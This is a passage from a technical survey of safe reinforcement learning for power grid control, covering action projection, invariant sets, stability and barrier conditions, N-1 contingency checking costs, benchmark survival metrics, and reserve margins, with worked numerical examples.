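Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. In the triangle network from the first section, line 1–3 has a limit of 100 MW and carries two thirds of generator 1's output and one third of generator 2's. In this example, demand at node 3 is 250 MW, and a local plant there supplies whatever the two generators don't. The policy proposes 120 MW from generator 1 and 90 MW from generator 2, which would put 80 + 30 = 110 MW on the line.

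Projection looks for the outputs a₁ and a₂ that

minimise (a₁ − 120)² + (a₂ − 90)² subject to ⅔a₁ + ⅓a₂ ≤ 100

This is a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly and reliably. With a single broken limit, it takes four lines of arithmetic:

1. The excess flow is 110 − 100 = 10 MW.
2. The squared sensitivities add up to (⅔)² + (⅓)² = 5/9.
3. Dividing the excess by this sum gives 18.
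4. Each generator comes down by 18 times its own sensitivity, which is 12 MW for generator 1 and 6 MW for generator 2.

The corrected outputs are 108 and 84 MW, the line carries exactly 100 MW, and the local plant rises from 40 to 58 MW.

"Closest" here means closest in megawatts, which isn't always cheapest. If the local plant costs $200 per megawatt-hour and the generators cost $50 and $100 as before, the correction adds $2,400 an hour. Cutting generator 1 alone by 15 MW would also have met the limit, for $2,250 an hour. A designer can fix this by weighting each generator's change by its cost.

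Each additional limit adds a constraint to the same programme. If generator 1 can't ramp below 110 MW in this step, the solution becomes 110 and 80 MW. The four-line calculation no longer works because two limits now bind at once.

### A safety layer with learned sensitivities

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made the four-line calculation the last layer of a policy network. Before reinforcement learning began, they trained a small neural network for each limit to learn the sensitivities from 1,000 episodes of random actions, so the sensitivities didn't have to be known in advance.

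They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent moved a ball towards a target inside a box or steered a spaceship between walls. Over ten runs of each task, the agents with the safety layer never broke a limit. When they instead penalised agents for coming near a wall, many episodes still ended in a violation at all six widths of penalty zone they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

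The layer avoided violations partly because it started correcting the ball 0.1 units from the wall of a box one unit wide, which left room for momentum and for errors in the learned sensitivities. The layer also assumes that only one limit binds at a time. This is often false on a grid, so a grid controller would need a full solver. In the ramping example, the layer would order 108 MW from generator 1, but the generator could only get down to 110 MW, and the line would carry 101.3 MW.

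When the training data came from a random agent that held one action for a whole episode, the learned model predicted more accurately but the layer protected less well. Control-room records could have the same weakness because staff rarely try unusual set-points.

Projection also hides from the policy how far its proposed action exceeded the limit. In the triangle, proposals of (120, 90) and (132, 96) both become (108, 84) and earn the same reward, although the second was twice as far over the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Building the projection into the policy network doesn't fix this, because the training signal passed back through the projection loses the component pointing towards the limit. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would distinguish the two proposals.

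### Staying where a safe action exists

Projection can't help once the grid is in an infeasible state. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, avoid such states by computing a safe set in advance, like the shields for the water tank and the solar house. Their controller adjusts the power of inverters to hold the frequency steady, and they construct it as follows:

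1. They describe the grid with linear equations, in which the next state depends on the present state, the control action and a disturbance of limited size.
2. They find a simple linear controller and a set of states, all within the limits, such that the controller keeps the grid in the set whatever the disturbance does. Control engineers call this a robust controlled-invariant set.
3. At each step, they compute the range of actions that keep the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. The range is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action.
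4. The policy network picks a point in that range.

The last step uses a formula instead of a quadratic programme. Suppose the linear controller would order 10 MW from a battery whose safe range is −20 to 50 MW. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1. An output of 0.5 gives 30 MW, halfway from 10 MW to the upper limit, and −0.5 gives −5 MW, halfway to the lower limit. Each output gives a different safe action, so there is no aliasing.

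The policy trained for 200 episodes of five seconds each on a simulated 9-bus grid with three generators, three controllable inverters and three fluctuating loads. The generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their normal positions. The policy never broke this limit during or after training, and it cost less to run than the linear controller. A second policy, trained with a hand-tuned penalty, broke the limit early on and then learned to stay within it. It broke the limit again in a test that the first policy passed with the same starting conditions and disturbances.

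This is good evidence that a penalty that works in training can fail afterwards, but weaker evidence for the guarantee itself, because the simulation used the same linearised equations as the proof. The equations also describe one fixed network. An outage changes them, so the guarantee no longer holds for a set computed for the intact grid. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in topology to future work.

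### Policies that cannot destabilise the grid

Another kind of guarantee is stability, which means that the grid settles after a disturbance instead of oscillating more and more widely. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero when the grid has settled and positive otherwise. If a controller always makes this quantity fall, the grid must settle.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, apply this to inverters that respond to the frequency at their own location. If the frequency deviates from nominal by ω, the inverter draws an amount of power u(ω) from the grid, or injects power when u is negative. The argument has four steps:

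1. Let V be the kinetic energy in the rotors' deviations from the frequency at which the grid will settle, ω\*, plus the energy in the angle differences across the lines, which act like stretched springs. The proof also adds a small technical term.
2. The generators' natural damping always reduces V. The inverter changes V at a rate of −(ω − ω\*) × (u(ω) − u(ω\*)).
3. If u rises whenever ω rises, the two brackets always have the same sign. Their product is then never negative, so the inverter can only reduce V.
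4. The small extra term makes V fall at a rate at least proportional to V, so the deviations die away exponentially.

The controller therefore only has to be an increasing function that passes through zero. The team built a neural network from straight-line pieces that can never slope downwards, so training can adjust the curve without breaking the condition. The condition doesn't depend on the lines' impedances or on which lines are in service, so it remains valid after an outage as long as the remaining grid can settle and the angle differences across its lines stay below 90 degrees. Tabas and Zhang's set is not robust to such changes in the grid.

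In a simulation of a 39-bus model of the New England grid, training appeared to converge with and without this structure. The training curve therefore did not reveal that the unconstrained controller would make the frequency oscillate widely in use.

Voltage control on local networks needs a second condition, because inverters there correct the voltage in repeated steps and can overshoot. If a change of one unit in reactive power moves the voltage by X, and the inverter changes its reactive power by s units for each unit of voltage error, then

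next error = (1 − X × s) × present error

With X = 0.5 and s = 1, the error halves at each step. With s = 5, the error is multiplied by −1.5 at each step, so a voltage that is 2% too high becomes 3% too low and then 4.5% too high. The error shrinks only if s is between 0 and 2/X. For a network with many inverters, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) derives an upper limit on s for each inverter and chooses the limits to leave the policies as much freedom as possible.

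The test used a standard 33-bus local network. Each inverter's controller trained for 500 episodes using only its own measurements, with a cost that combined voltage errors and control effort. From random starting points, the best linear controller had an average cost of 0.44. The learned controllers averaged 0.38 when they all had the same slope limit and 0.36, or 18% less than the linear controller, when the limits were chosen individually. A neural network trained without a slope limit was unstable.

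Even in a stable system, the voltage can leave the permitted 5% band on its way back to normal. The model also limits how much each inverter may change its reactive power in one step, but not the total it can supply or absorb. Real inverters have a limited total capacity, and a shortage of reactive power absorption drove the Iberian blackout.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function deals with limits on the way to the settled state. Let h be the room left before a limit, such as the distance between the present frequency and the lowest permitted one. The condition is

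rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a positive constant. The closer the state is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach. At the limit itself h is zero, so the state may only stay there or move away. A controller that always meets the condition never crosses the limit. A large a allows a fast approach followed by a sharp correction, and a small a forces the controller to act earlier.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid whose rotors store 150,000 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy loses a 1,200 MW plant. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,200 ÷ (2 × 150,000) = 0.2 Hz per second. With a lower limit of 49.5 Hz and a = 0.5 per second, batteries would have to respond as follows if nothing else did:

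| Frequency (Hz) | Room left (Hz) | Fastest permitted fall (Hz/s) | Battery power needed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 49.9 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 49.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 300 |
| 49.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 900 |
| 49.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

In practice, other plants also raise their output. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plants' speed governors respond over the first seconds and central control responds over tens of seconds to minutes. The batteries can ramp down as the governors take over.

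If the batteries have only 600 MW available and nothing else responds, they reach full power at 49.7 Hz, and the frequency crosses the limit two seconds later. A barrier function therefore determines when the controller uses operating reserve but can't replace it.

A designer applies the condition to a learned policy by adding it to the quadratic programme from the start of this section, which then changes the policy's command as little as the condition allows. For frequency, this correction has to happen within a fraction of a second, so the quadratic programme has to run in the inverter itself. A policy that decides every five minutes can help only by leaving the inverters enough spare power.

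### What the proofs assume

| Controller | What holds | Model | Capacity | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | The predicted value stays within its limit at the next step | Accurate learned sensitivities | One step is enough to correct, and only one limit binds | Present state at each step |
| Invariant set | Angles and frequencies stay within limits | Linear, with all errors inside an assumed bound | The calculation includes inverter limits | Angles and frequencies of all generators, every 0.05 s |
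| Increasing frequency controller | Frequency settles | Lossless lines and steady voltages | The design includes output limits | Local frequency, without delay |
| Slope-limited voltage controller | Voltage settles | Linear, with a known network | Enough total reactive power | Local voltage at each step |
| Ideal barrier filter for frequency | Frequency stays within limits | Linear and accurate | Enough spare power at the inverters | State of the whole grid, without delay |

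The capacity column needs the closest checking. Mo and Liu (2025), in *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety*, point out that many frequency controllers ignore the limits on generators' output or enforce them only once the frequency has settled. A plant can't follow a command outside its limits, so the proof no longer describes the actual grid. Their controller enforces the limits while the frequency is still changing as well as after it settles.

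Most barrier methods for power systems use a reduced set of equations that eliminates the voltages, so they can't enforce a voltage limit. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, keep the full network equations and add an offline calculation that encloses every state the grid could reach under disturbances of limited size. They certify frequency and voltage safety this way on a two-area test system and on the 39-bus system. Their analysis holds only while the equations stay smooth, so it doesn't cover moments when equipment hits a hard limit or switches, such as the series of protection trips in the Iberian collapse.

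### How large the remaining violations can be

The guarantee assumes that inverters measure the whole grid without delay and have unlimited power, but no real inverter meets these conditions. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) work out what happens to the guarantee when they hold only approximately.

They replace the ideal filter in the last row of the table with one that each inverter can run alone. The inverter measures its local frequency and how fast it is changing. If the frequency is falling faster than the barrier condition permits, the filter keeps raising the inverter's power, in proportion to the excess, until the fall is slow enough. Once the frequency recovers, the extra power fades to zero. A time constant ε sets how quickly the filter reacts.

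They then bound the distance between the grid's path under this filter and its path under the ideal one, which never breaks the limit. If both start from the same state, the bound has the form

violation ≤ G × (A × ε + e + B × s)

where e is the measurement error, s is the power that the filter requests but the inverter can't deliver, and A, B and G depend on the grid and the disturbance. A faster filter shrinks only the first term. Poor measurements and missing capacity leave a possible violation however fast the filter is.

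The tests simulated the inverters' electronics in detail on a modified 39-bus, 60 Hz system with five generators and five inverter sites. Demand jumped by 300, 150 and 75 MW at three places at once, and the frequency at the inverters had to stay within 0.07 Hz of nominal. The frequency fell below this range at several sites without the filter, but stayed within it at every site with the filter. The filter also kept every site within the range when inverters replaced two more generators.

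Two further tests correspond to terms in the bound. When the team capped the inverters' power, two sites hit the cap and the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. When they slowed the filter, violations appeared once ε passed about 0.012 seconds, less than one cycle of the alternating current, and grew with ε.

The bound is more useful for identifying causes than for its numerical value. G grows exponentially with the time the filter has been active, so the bound becomes very loose in a long disturbance. The bound also applies to the simplified model, and violations occurred at smaller values of ε in the detailed simulation than in the simplified one. A designer would have to choose ε from detailed simulations.

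The jumps in demand are also a less severe test than losing a power station. The proof requires each inverter's gain to stay below a limit that depends on the inertia and the network, and losing a generator removes its inertia, so the limit would change at the moment of the fault. The filter has no learned part, and the team tested it on top of conventional frequency control. It could be used with a learned policy in the same way, since it only adjusts the final power command, but the experiments don't cover this.

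## Building N-1 security into a learned controller

The filters in the previous section keep the grid within its limits before any contingency occurs. N-1 security is harder to impose because the controller has to solve a power flow for every contingency to test a single action, whereas testing an action against a line limit takes only one.

### What the check costs

Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, timed the check on a standard 300-bus test grid. About 268 line outages needed testing, not counting some 15 that would split the network. Each AC power flow took about 12 milliseconds, so testing one action took

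268 × 12 ms ≈ 3.2 seconds.

A controller would need 5.4 minutes to check 100 candidate actions for N-1 security if it solved the contingency cases one after another, which is longer than Grid2Op's five-minute step. Testing the same candidates against base-case limits alone would take 1.2 seconds. Ten million training steps with one N-1 check each would take just over a year, or about a century if an action mask tested 100 candidates at every step.

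The outages don't depend on one another, so many processors can solve them side by side. Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, compared solvers on a grid with 2,869 nodes and 3,804 outages. The last two columns below multiply their timings up:

| Solver | Time per outage | One action | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 2.35 ms | 8.9 s | 15 min |
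| 80 processor cores | 0.126 ms | 0.5 s | 48 s |
| Graphics processor, accurate variant | 0.342 ms | 1.3 s | 2.2 min |
| Graphics processor, fast variant | 0.155 ms | 0.6 s | 59 s |

The fast variant solved only about 90% of the outages. It fails when an outage moves the grid too far from its starting state, so the unsolved cases probably include some of the most dangerous ones. Both GPU variants also reuse one large matrix calculation for the intact grid. A switching action changes the intact grid, so the controller would have to repeat or correct that calculation for each action it considers.

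An exhaustive check is therefore fast enough to use when a controller chooses between actions, even on a large grid. Checks still take a lot of computing time in training, where ten million single checks would occupy the 80 cores for 55 days.

### Ways round the cost

Designers can test fewer outages, replace the AC power flow with a calculation that needs less computing, or run the calculations before the controller goes into service. The methods differ in whether N-1 security influences training, whether the controller checks it before acting, and whether it is guaranteed.

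| Approach | Trains on N-1 | Checks N-1 before acting | Guarantees N-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line outages during training | On a sample of outages | No | No |
| Reward on post-outage loading | Yes | No | No |
| Linear screen | Optional | Approximately | No |
| Learned overload predictor | Only if its training data include outages | Approximately, on the same condition | No |
| Tree search | Only if the search includes outages | On the same condition | No |
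| Filter on substation layouts | Limits the available actions | No | Only against cutting off a generator or load |
| Full power flow for every outage | Optional | Yes | For listed outages, if a secure action exists |
| Security-constrained optimal power flow | No training needed | Yes | The same, within its power flow model |

### Line outages during training

The simplest method is to disconnect lines while the policy trains. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each episode began with one random line outage. After several hundred episodes, the agent could usually restore the voltages in fewer than two actions. But an agent trained this way learns only to repair a grid after a fault, because it never has to prepare for one.

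Grid2Op's opponent disconnects lines in the middle of an episode, so an agent that has left the grid heavily loaded is penalized later. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) tested whether training against such attacks teaches agents to prepare for outages. It evaluated agents with an N-1 reward, which measures how well the grid is prepared for an outage, not how well the agent responds to one. The adversarially trained agent scored much better than the others. For every line the opponent could attack, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under this agent than under a rule that only reconnects lines.

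The paper concludes that adversarial training makes an agent robust without computationally intensive N-1 simulations during operation. The results support only the weaker claim that it reduces the probability of overload, whereas a hard constraint must rule overload out.

### Rewarding room to spare after an outage

A designer can also put the N-1 criterion into the reward. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, did this on a 9-bus grid. At each step, the simulator removes every transmission line in turn and counts the overloads that would follow. The agent can switch lines, redispatch generators or adjust their voltage, and it trains with PPO on the reward

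1 − 25n₀ − 0.5n₁ + 20ζ − costs

where n₀ is the number of overloads now, n₁ is the number after single-line outages, and ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the grid's most persistent oscillation dies away. The costs include 0.02 per megawatt of redispatch.

Training took 500,000 steps and about 15 hours per run. The team then tested the agents on 500 unseen episodes of 20 steps, in which demand drifted at random and sometimes jumped by about half. The average N-1 penalty was at most 0.021 per episode in any run. At 0.5 per overload, the worst run had 21 post-outage overloads in 10,000 steps. The corresponding base-case figure is one overload.

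This is a good result for a penalty, but the agent can still violate the N-1 criterion if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Raising the damping ratio ζ by 0.025 adds as much reward as one post-outage overload takes away. In one test episode, the agent reached a damping ratio of 15.4%, compared with 7.8% for a policy that acts only when a limit is at risk. At these weights, a gain of that size would offset the penalty for three post-outage overloads at every step.

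It is also unclear how much the N-1 term contributed. Every trained agent had it, and the untrained policy did badly mainly because one generator exceeded its output limits. The study also doesn't test the computational burden, because the 9-bus grid has only six lines.

Another option is to do the N-1 calculations offline and train the policy to imitate the results. The "N-1 teacher" in *Managing power grids through topology actions* simulates every switching action with each line in a subset removed in turn, and favours the actions that keep the highest line loading low. The learned agent starts from a policy trained to imitate these choices, but it doesn't check for N-1 security when it acts.

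LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, announced a talk about agents that learn to use switching to relieve overloads after a fault. The agents train with the security analysis in PowSyBl, an open-source toolkit for grid calculations. This analysis reproduces the N-1 assessment. The announcement includes no results.

### Linear screens and learned predictors

A linear screen scores all 268 outages on the 300-bus grid in under a millisecond, so a designer can run it at every training step. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier Q-learning agent that used the sensitivities from such a screen to guide its exploration.

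The screen is least reliable when the grid is under stress, which is when the operator needs it most. Manoharan raised demand on a 1,354-bus grid until 34% of outages broke a line limit. Of the outages that the screen passed as safe, 33.5% also broke one, so the screen did no better than chance. Adding a 10% safety margin didn't help. On the 300-bus grid, where only 4% of outages broke a limit, the screen separated safe outages from unsafe ones well. Manoharan proposes auditing a random sample of the skipped outages with full power flows.

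A controller that switches lines also has to keep the screen's sensitivity factors up to date. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, report that their entry to a 2026 competition failed to do this. Their code recomputed the factors from a copy of the grid that the competition platform never updated, so the controller kept using the factors for the initial topology.

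A neural network can replace the linear formula. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses a network trained only on the intact grid. It represents the lost line as a change in the power injected into the intact grid, as line outage distribution factors do. The method repeatedly adjusts the injections and reruns the network. If the result converges, it solves the post-outage equations to within the network's error.

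Other learned predictors estimate the effect of an action instead of an outage. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, present the Gibbs-prior method whose decision times appeared in the first section. It acts only when a line is heavily loaded, and works as follows:

1. A graph neural network, trained on simulated actions and then frozen, predicts the highest line loading one step after each available action.
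2. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest predictions, for example 512 out of 66,978.
3. It adds a bonus for low predicted loading to the policy's own scores and picks from the shortlist.

On the 14-substation grid, the method matched an exhaustive one-step search and survived every full week. On the 118-substation grid, the only one with an opponent that disconnects lines, it lasted 435 steps on average, or about 36 hours. PPO alone lasted 113 steps, and a specialised competition agent lasted 718. Each of these averages covers only five test episodes.

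The predictor's data include no hypothetical outages, so the method neither trains for N-1 security nor checks it. A designer could train the same network to predict the worst loading after any single outage. Each training example would then require simulating every such outage instead of running one power flow, but the controller would be no slower in use.

Predicting further ahead looks much harder. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict which candidate actions would let the grid survive contingencies 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that let the grid survive and one that didn't, the simpler models ranked them correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

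### Search and checks at decision time

Tree search simulates sequences of actions before choosing the first one. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) built an AlphaZero-style agent for the 14-substation grid that ran up to 250 simulations per decision. The best version survived 98.4% of a four-week episode, compared with 91.8% for the strongest PPO agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. It needed about 40 million training steps, while PPO needed about 100,000.

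That version had the simplest reward, 1 for each step survived. None of the six rewards the team tried included the loading after an outage. A version that searched without guidance from a learned policy or value function did almost as well as the guided ones, and learned faster. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' competition entry has no learned part, and the learned components they tried brought no detectable benefit. In both cases most of the performance seems to come from simulation, which is also the natural place to add an N-1 check. But if each of the 250 simulations required one sweep on the 300-bus grid, a decision would take at least 13 minutes on one processor core.

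*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* describes a version that needs less computation. The controller simulates only the ten actions that its neural network ranks highest, each with every single-line outage, and carries out the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every candidate would leave an overload after some outage, it ignores outages and picks the action with the lowest loading in the base case. This fallback doesn't distinguish an action that fails for one outage from one that fails for thirty, although the first is much better. The check also leaves out one line whose loss always starts a cascade within three steps. This lets the controller compare actions on the remaining lines, but the grid never fully meets the N-1 criterion.

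A designer can instead remove risky actions in advance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) excludes from its action set every substation layout that would connect a generator or load to the grid through a single line. This gives what the paper calls structural N-1 security. It prevents one fault from cutting off a generator or load if all lines were in service beforehand, but it doesn't prevent overloads.

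### Security-constrained optimal power flow

Grid engineers conventionally obtain N-1 security by optimisation. Security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF) finds the cheapest dispatch that respects the limits both in the base case and after every listed contingency. Since only a few of the post-outage limits usually matter, a solver can add them as it needs them. The iterative method in *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) follows this pattern:

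1. Find the best redispatch that respects the base-case limits.
2. Calculate the flows after each outage, and mark an outage as critical if it overloads at least one remaining line.
3. Add the limits for the critical outages and solve again, until no critical outages remain.

In the three-line corridor from earlier, the first solution would carry 240 MW, which fails the N-1 test. The solver then requires 1.5 times each line's flow to stay within 100 MW, and the second solution carries 200 MW.

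The result is secure against every listed outage, provided that a solution exists and the power flow model is accurate. That method uses DC power flow, so it misses the same problems as the linear screen. SCOPF also normally treats the topology as fixed. Han and colleagues' monograph covers choosing the topology as well, including switching after a fault to restore security and constraints that keep the network connected after contingencies.

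Neural networks can speed up SCOPF as well. *Loop-OPF* (2026) is a learned solver tested on the 300-bus grid with outages of the 32 lines that carried the most power. Its dispatch was secure in all 2,000 test cases. Without a repair step to correct their output, two other learned methods were secure in only 1.4% and 15.7% of cases, and their worst post-outage overloads averaged 18.4 MW and 12.7 MW. The 32 outages are about an eighth of the 268 that Manoharan tested on the same grid.

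SCOPF could also serve as a safety layer for a learned policy if the designer added the post-outage limits to the quadratic programme that projects each action onto the nearest safe one. For redispatch, this would be the closest available option to a hard N-1 constraint. None of the learned controllers above includes such a layer.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller solves a similar programme, but it applies post-outage limits only to outages scheduled for the next four hours, and it can violate those limits for a penalty. This penalty is lower than the one for curtailing wind or solar power, so the controller will sometimes choose an insecure dispatch to avoid curtailment. Removing the post-outage limits had no detectable effect on how many test scenarios the controller completed.

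### What surviving random outages shows

Most of these controllers have been judged by how long the grid survives, sometimes while an opponent disconnects lines, but survival time is weak evidence of N-1 security.

The 2026 competition used a 118-bus grid with 186 lines and scenarios lasting a week. An exhaustive check would test 186 outages at each of 2,016 steps, or about 375,000 cases. The opponent could attack only 22 of the lines. In 764 local test runs, it attacked 2,378 times, or about three times per scenario. If losing one particular line out of the 22 would black out the grid at any time during the week, three outages chosen at random would miss that line 87% of the time.

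A controller can also raise its survival score by making the grid less secure. Under the competition's rules, the opponent cancels an attack if any of its target lines in the same region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues exploited this by keeping one line disconnected in each of the three regions. The number of attacks fell from 2,378 to 62, and the controller completed 706 of the 764 scenarios instead of 679, but the grid had three fewer lines to absorb a real fault. The team acknowledges that the gain depends on this rule, and that an attacker able to choose another line could exploit the lost redundancy. Training a policy on survival against the same opponent would also reward keeping lines disconnected.

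Zetto and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict. The structural N-1 filter cut the 14-substation grid's 405 actions to 82, and the agent did worse with those 82 than with a set of 203 that excluded only duplicates. They suggest that the filter removed unusual layouts that the agent needed to relieve congestion. If so, the benchmark was rewarding layouts in which a single fault could cut off a generator or customer.

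Unlike a static N-1 check, survival tests whether the policy responds to an outage in time, with some equipment still in its cooldown, and whether its response keeps working until the line returns. Under corrective security, which accepts a prepared remedy, each outage survived without a lasting overload is a passed test for one line at one operating point. Survival does not test the lines that the opponent never attacks.

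Direct tests of learned agents against a list of contingencies are recent. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) screened an agent against the loss of several components at once and reports no known earlier use of contingency screening to analyse a reinforcement learning agent. Marchesini and colleagues list N-1 security among the improvements that environments like RL2Grid still need. They recommend replacing random opponents with an exhaustive treatment of outages, adversaries tailored to the method under test, or both.

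## Reserve margins and slack: why a cost-minimising controller uses up spare capacity

The methods in the previous sections forbid some operating points, but few give a controller a reason to stay well away from them. A cost-minimising controller therefore tends to run the grid at a limit, where a small error is enough to violate it. Slack is the distance between the operating point and the nearest limit, measured after the worst credible contingency.

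The three-line corridor from earlier has no slack when it carries its secure maximum of 200 MW, because losing one line would load the other two to 100%. An operator who looked only at the base case would see each line two thirds full and conclude that there was plenty of room.

### Why the cheapest point lies on a limit

Suppose an expensive plant is running while a cheaper one has capacity left, and every limit has room to spare. The controller could then save money by moving 1 MW of production from the expensive plant to the cheap one, and it would still meet every limit. So at the cheapest permitted operating point, at least one limit must be binding, meaning the point sits exactly on that limit.

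The cheapest dispatch for the triangle network in the first section loaded line 1–3 to its 100 MW limit, which left no spare capacity on that line. On a grid without congestion, the cheapest plants run at full output and hold no reserve.

Adding constraints doesn't change the pattern:

- A Lagrangian multiplier falls towards zero while the policy is within its budget. At zero, nothing in the training objective favours a loading of 60% over one of 99%.
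- A shield with a threshold of 100% accepts an action that leads to 99.9%.
- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which lies on the edge of the safe set.
- Security-constrained optimal power flow found 200 MW for the corridor, the most that the N-1 limits allow.

A reward function can include a term for slack, as RL2Grid's does for spare line capacity. That term covers only the base case, and because its weight is fixed, a controller can still give up slack whenever doing so gains more reward elsewhere.

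### What a prediction error does at the limit

A controller can only predict the loading that its action will cause. Suppose the prediction error follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 3% of the line's limit. A controller that aims for 100% of the limit will exceed it half the time. If it aims for 95%, it will exceed the limit when the loading is more than 5/3 = 1.67 standard errors above the prediction. This happens in 4.8% of steps, or about 14 times a day with five-minute steps.

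Those 14 steps may also be consecutive, because an error caused by a poor wind forecast or a wrong line parameter can last for hours. The line would then be overloaded for 70 minutes, but Grid2Op disconnects a line after three overloaded steps.

Breaches become more frequent as more limits bind. If two lines are each predicted to be loaded to 95% of their limits and their prediction errors are independent, at least one exceeds its limit in 9.3% of steps.

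Choosing between many actions adds a further bias. An action that would really load the line to 101% has a 2.3% chance of passing a 95% threshold, because its predicted loading would have to be at least two standard errors too low. With ten such actions and independent errors, there is a 21% chance that at least one passes. A controller that searches thousands of switching actions will tend to find ones whose predicted loadings are too low.

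### Constraint tightening and its price

The usual remedy is constraint tightening, which replaces the real limit F with a stricter one, F − m, where m is the margin. The controller then runs at the stricter limit, so the margin absorbs the errors.

In the triangle network, lowering the limit on line 1–3 by 1 MW forces 3 MW of production to move from the $50 generator to the $100 one. Each megawatt of margin therefore costs $150 an hour. The table combines this with the 3% prediction error:

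| Target loading | Cost per hour | Steps over the real limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15,000 | 144 a day |
| 97% | $15,450 | 46 a day |
| 95% | $15,750 | 14 a day |
| 90% | $16,500 | 1 in 8 days |
| 89% | $16,650 | 1 in 4 weeks |

Reducing breaches to about one a month raises the cost by 11%. The last rows depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Real errors are often larger than a normal distribution predicts, in which case the same margin would allow more breaches.

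To make a grid N-1 secure, the designer has to tighten the post-outage limits rather than the base-case limit. With the base-case limit tightened to 95% loading, the corridor would still carry 285 MW, above its secure 200 MW.

If the constraint is a budget for a whole episode, prediction errors add up over time. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for a policy trained on recorded data, that the probability of exceeding the budget falls exponentially as the margin grows. The proof requires the margin to exceed σ × H, where σ bounds the error in predicting how much of the budget each step uses and H is the number of steps. A month has 8,640 five-minute steps. If the budget is five overloads a month, the margin can't usefully be larger than five, so σ would have to stay below about 0.0006, which is very demanding when predicting a rare event.

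A fixed margin is larger than necessary in calm conditions and may be too small in volatile ones. The method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the margin while the controller runs. When a monitored ratio rises above 1, the method lowers the safety threshold in proportion to the excess and replaces actions that no longer pass with lower-risk ones. The paper describes its guarantee as conditional on the quality of the cost estimate, so a predictor that is wrong with high confidence would invalidate it.

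### Reserve in unit commitment

Unit commitment is the problem of choosing which plants run in each hour at the lowest total cost. Total output must match demand, each running plant must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and plants can change output only at a limited rate. A plant that starts or stops must also stay in that state for a minimum time. Because most cold plants can't start within minutes, the choice of which plants run largely determines how much operating reserve exists.

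Nothing in that list requires reserve. Suppose an area needs 950 MW and has three 500 MW plants. The cheapest schedule normally runs two of them at 475 MW each. If one trips, the other can add only 25 MW, and the area is 450 MW short. If the schedule must cover the largest loss, the third plant has to run too. Each plant then produces about 317 MW, and any two can carry the whole load if they can ramp up in time. The extra cost is mainly the fuel that the third plant burns just to stay on.

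A reserve requirement limits how far slack can shrink, but the amount above the requirement still varies a lot. *Dynamic Operational Reserve Margin Assessment from Risk-Constrained Unit Commitment States* (Shukla, Regev and colleagues, 2026) schedules 462 generators with data from PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. It counts only the extra output that running plants could deliver within five minutes, then subtracts the reserve requirement. The remainder averaged 25% of demand on the base-case day but fell to 1.8% at the tightest moment. Removing a generator raised the average to 30%, because the optimiser brought more plants online to replace it. Installed capacity would have suggested a much larger margin throughout the day. The model leaves out the transmission network, so it can't show whether the reserve could reach where it was needed.

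Adding reserve can conflict with other limits. *Managing Power Balance and Reserve Feasibility in the AC Unit Commitment Problem* (2024) finds that schedules that simply prioritise reserve can have no feasible AC power flow.

### Reserve at a price in SafeOR-Gym

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine planning and scheduling tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. One is unit commitment with five generators over 24 hours. At each step, the agent sets every generator's status and output, and the simulator corrects choices that break the plants' operating rules.

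The task is a CMDP. In the single-node version, the safety cost covers minimum running and resting times and ramp limits. Reserve is in the reward, which loses

C × max(R − Σ r_g, 0)

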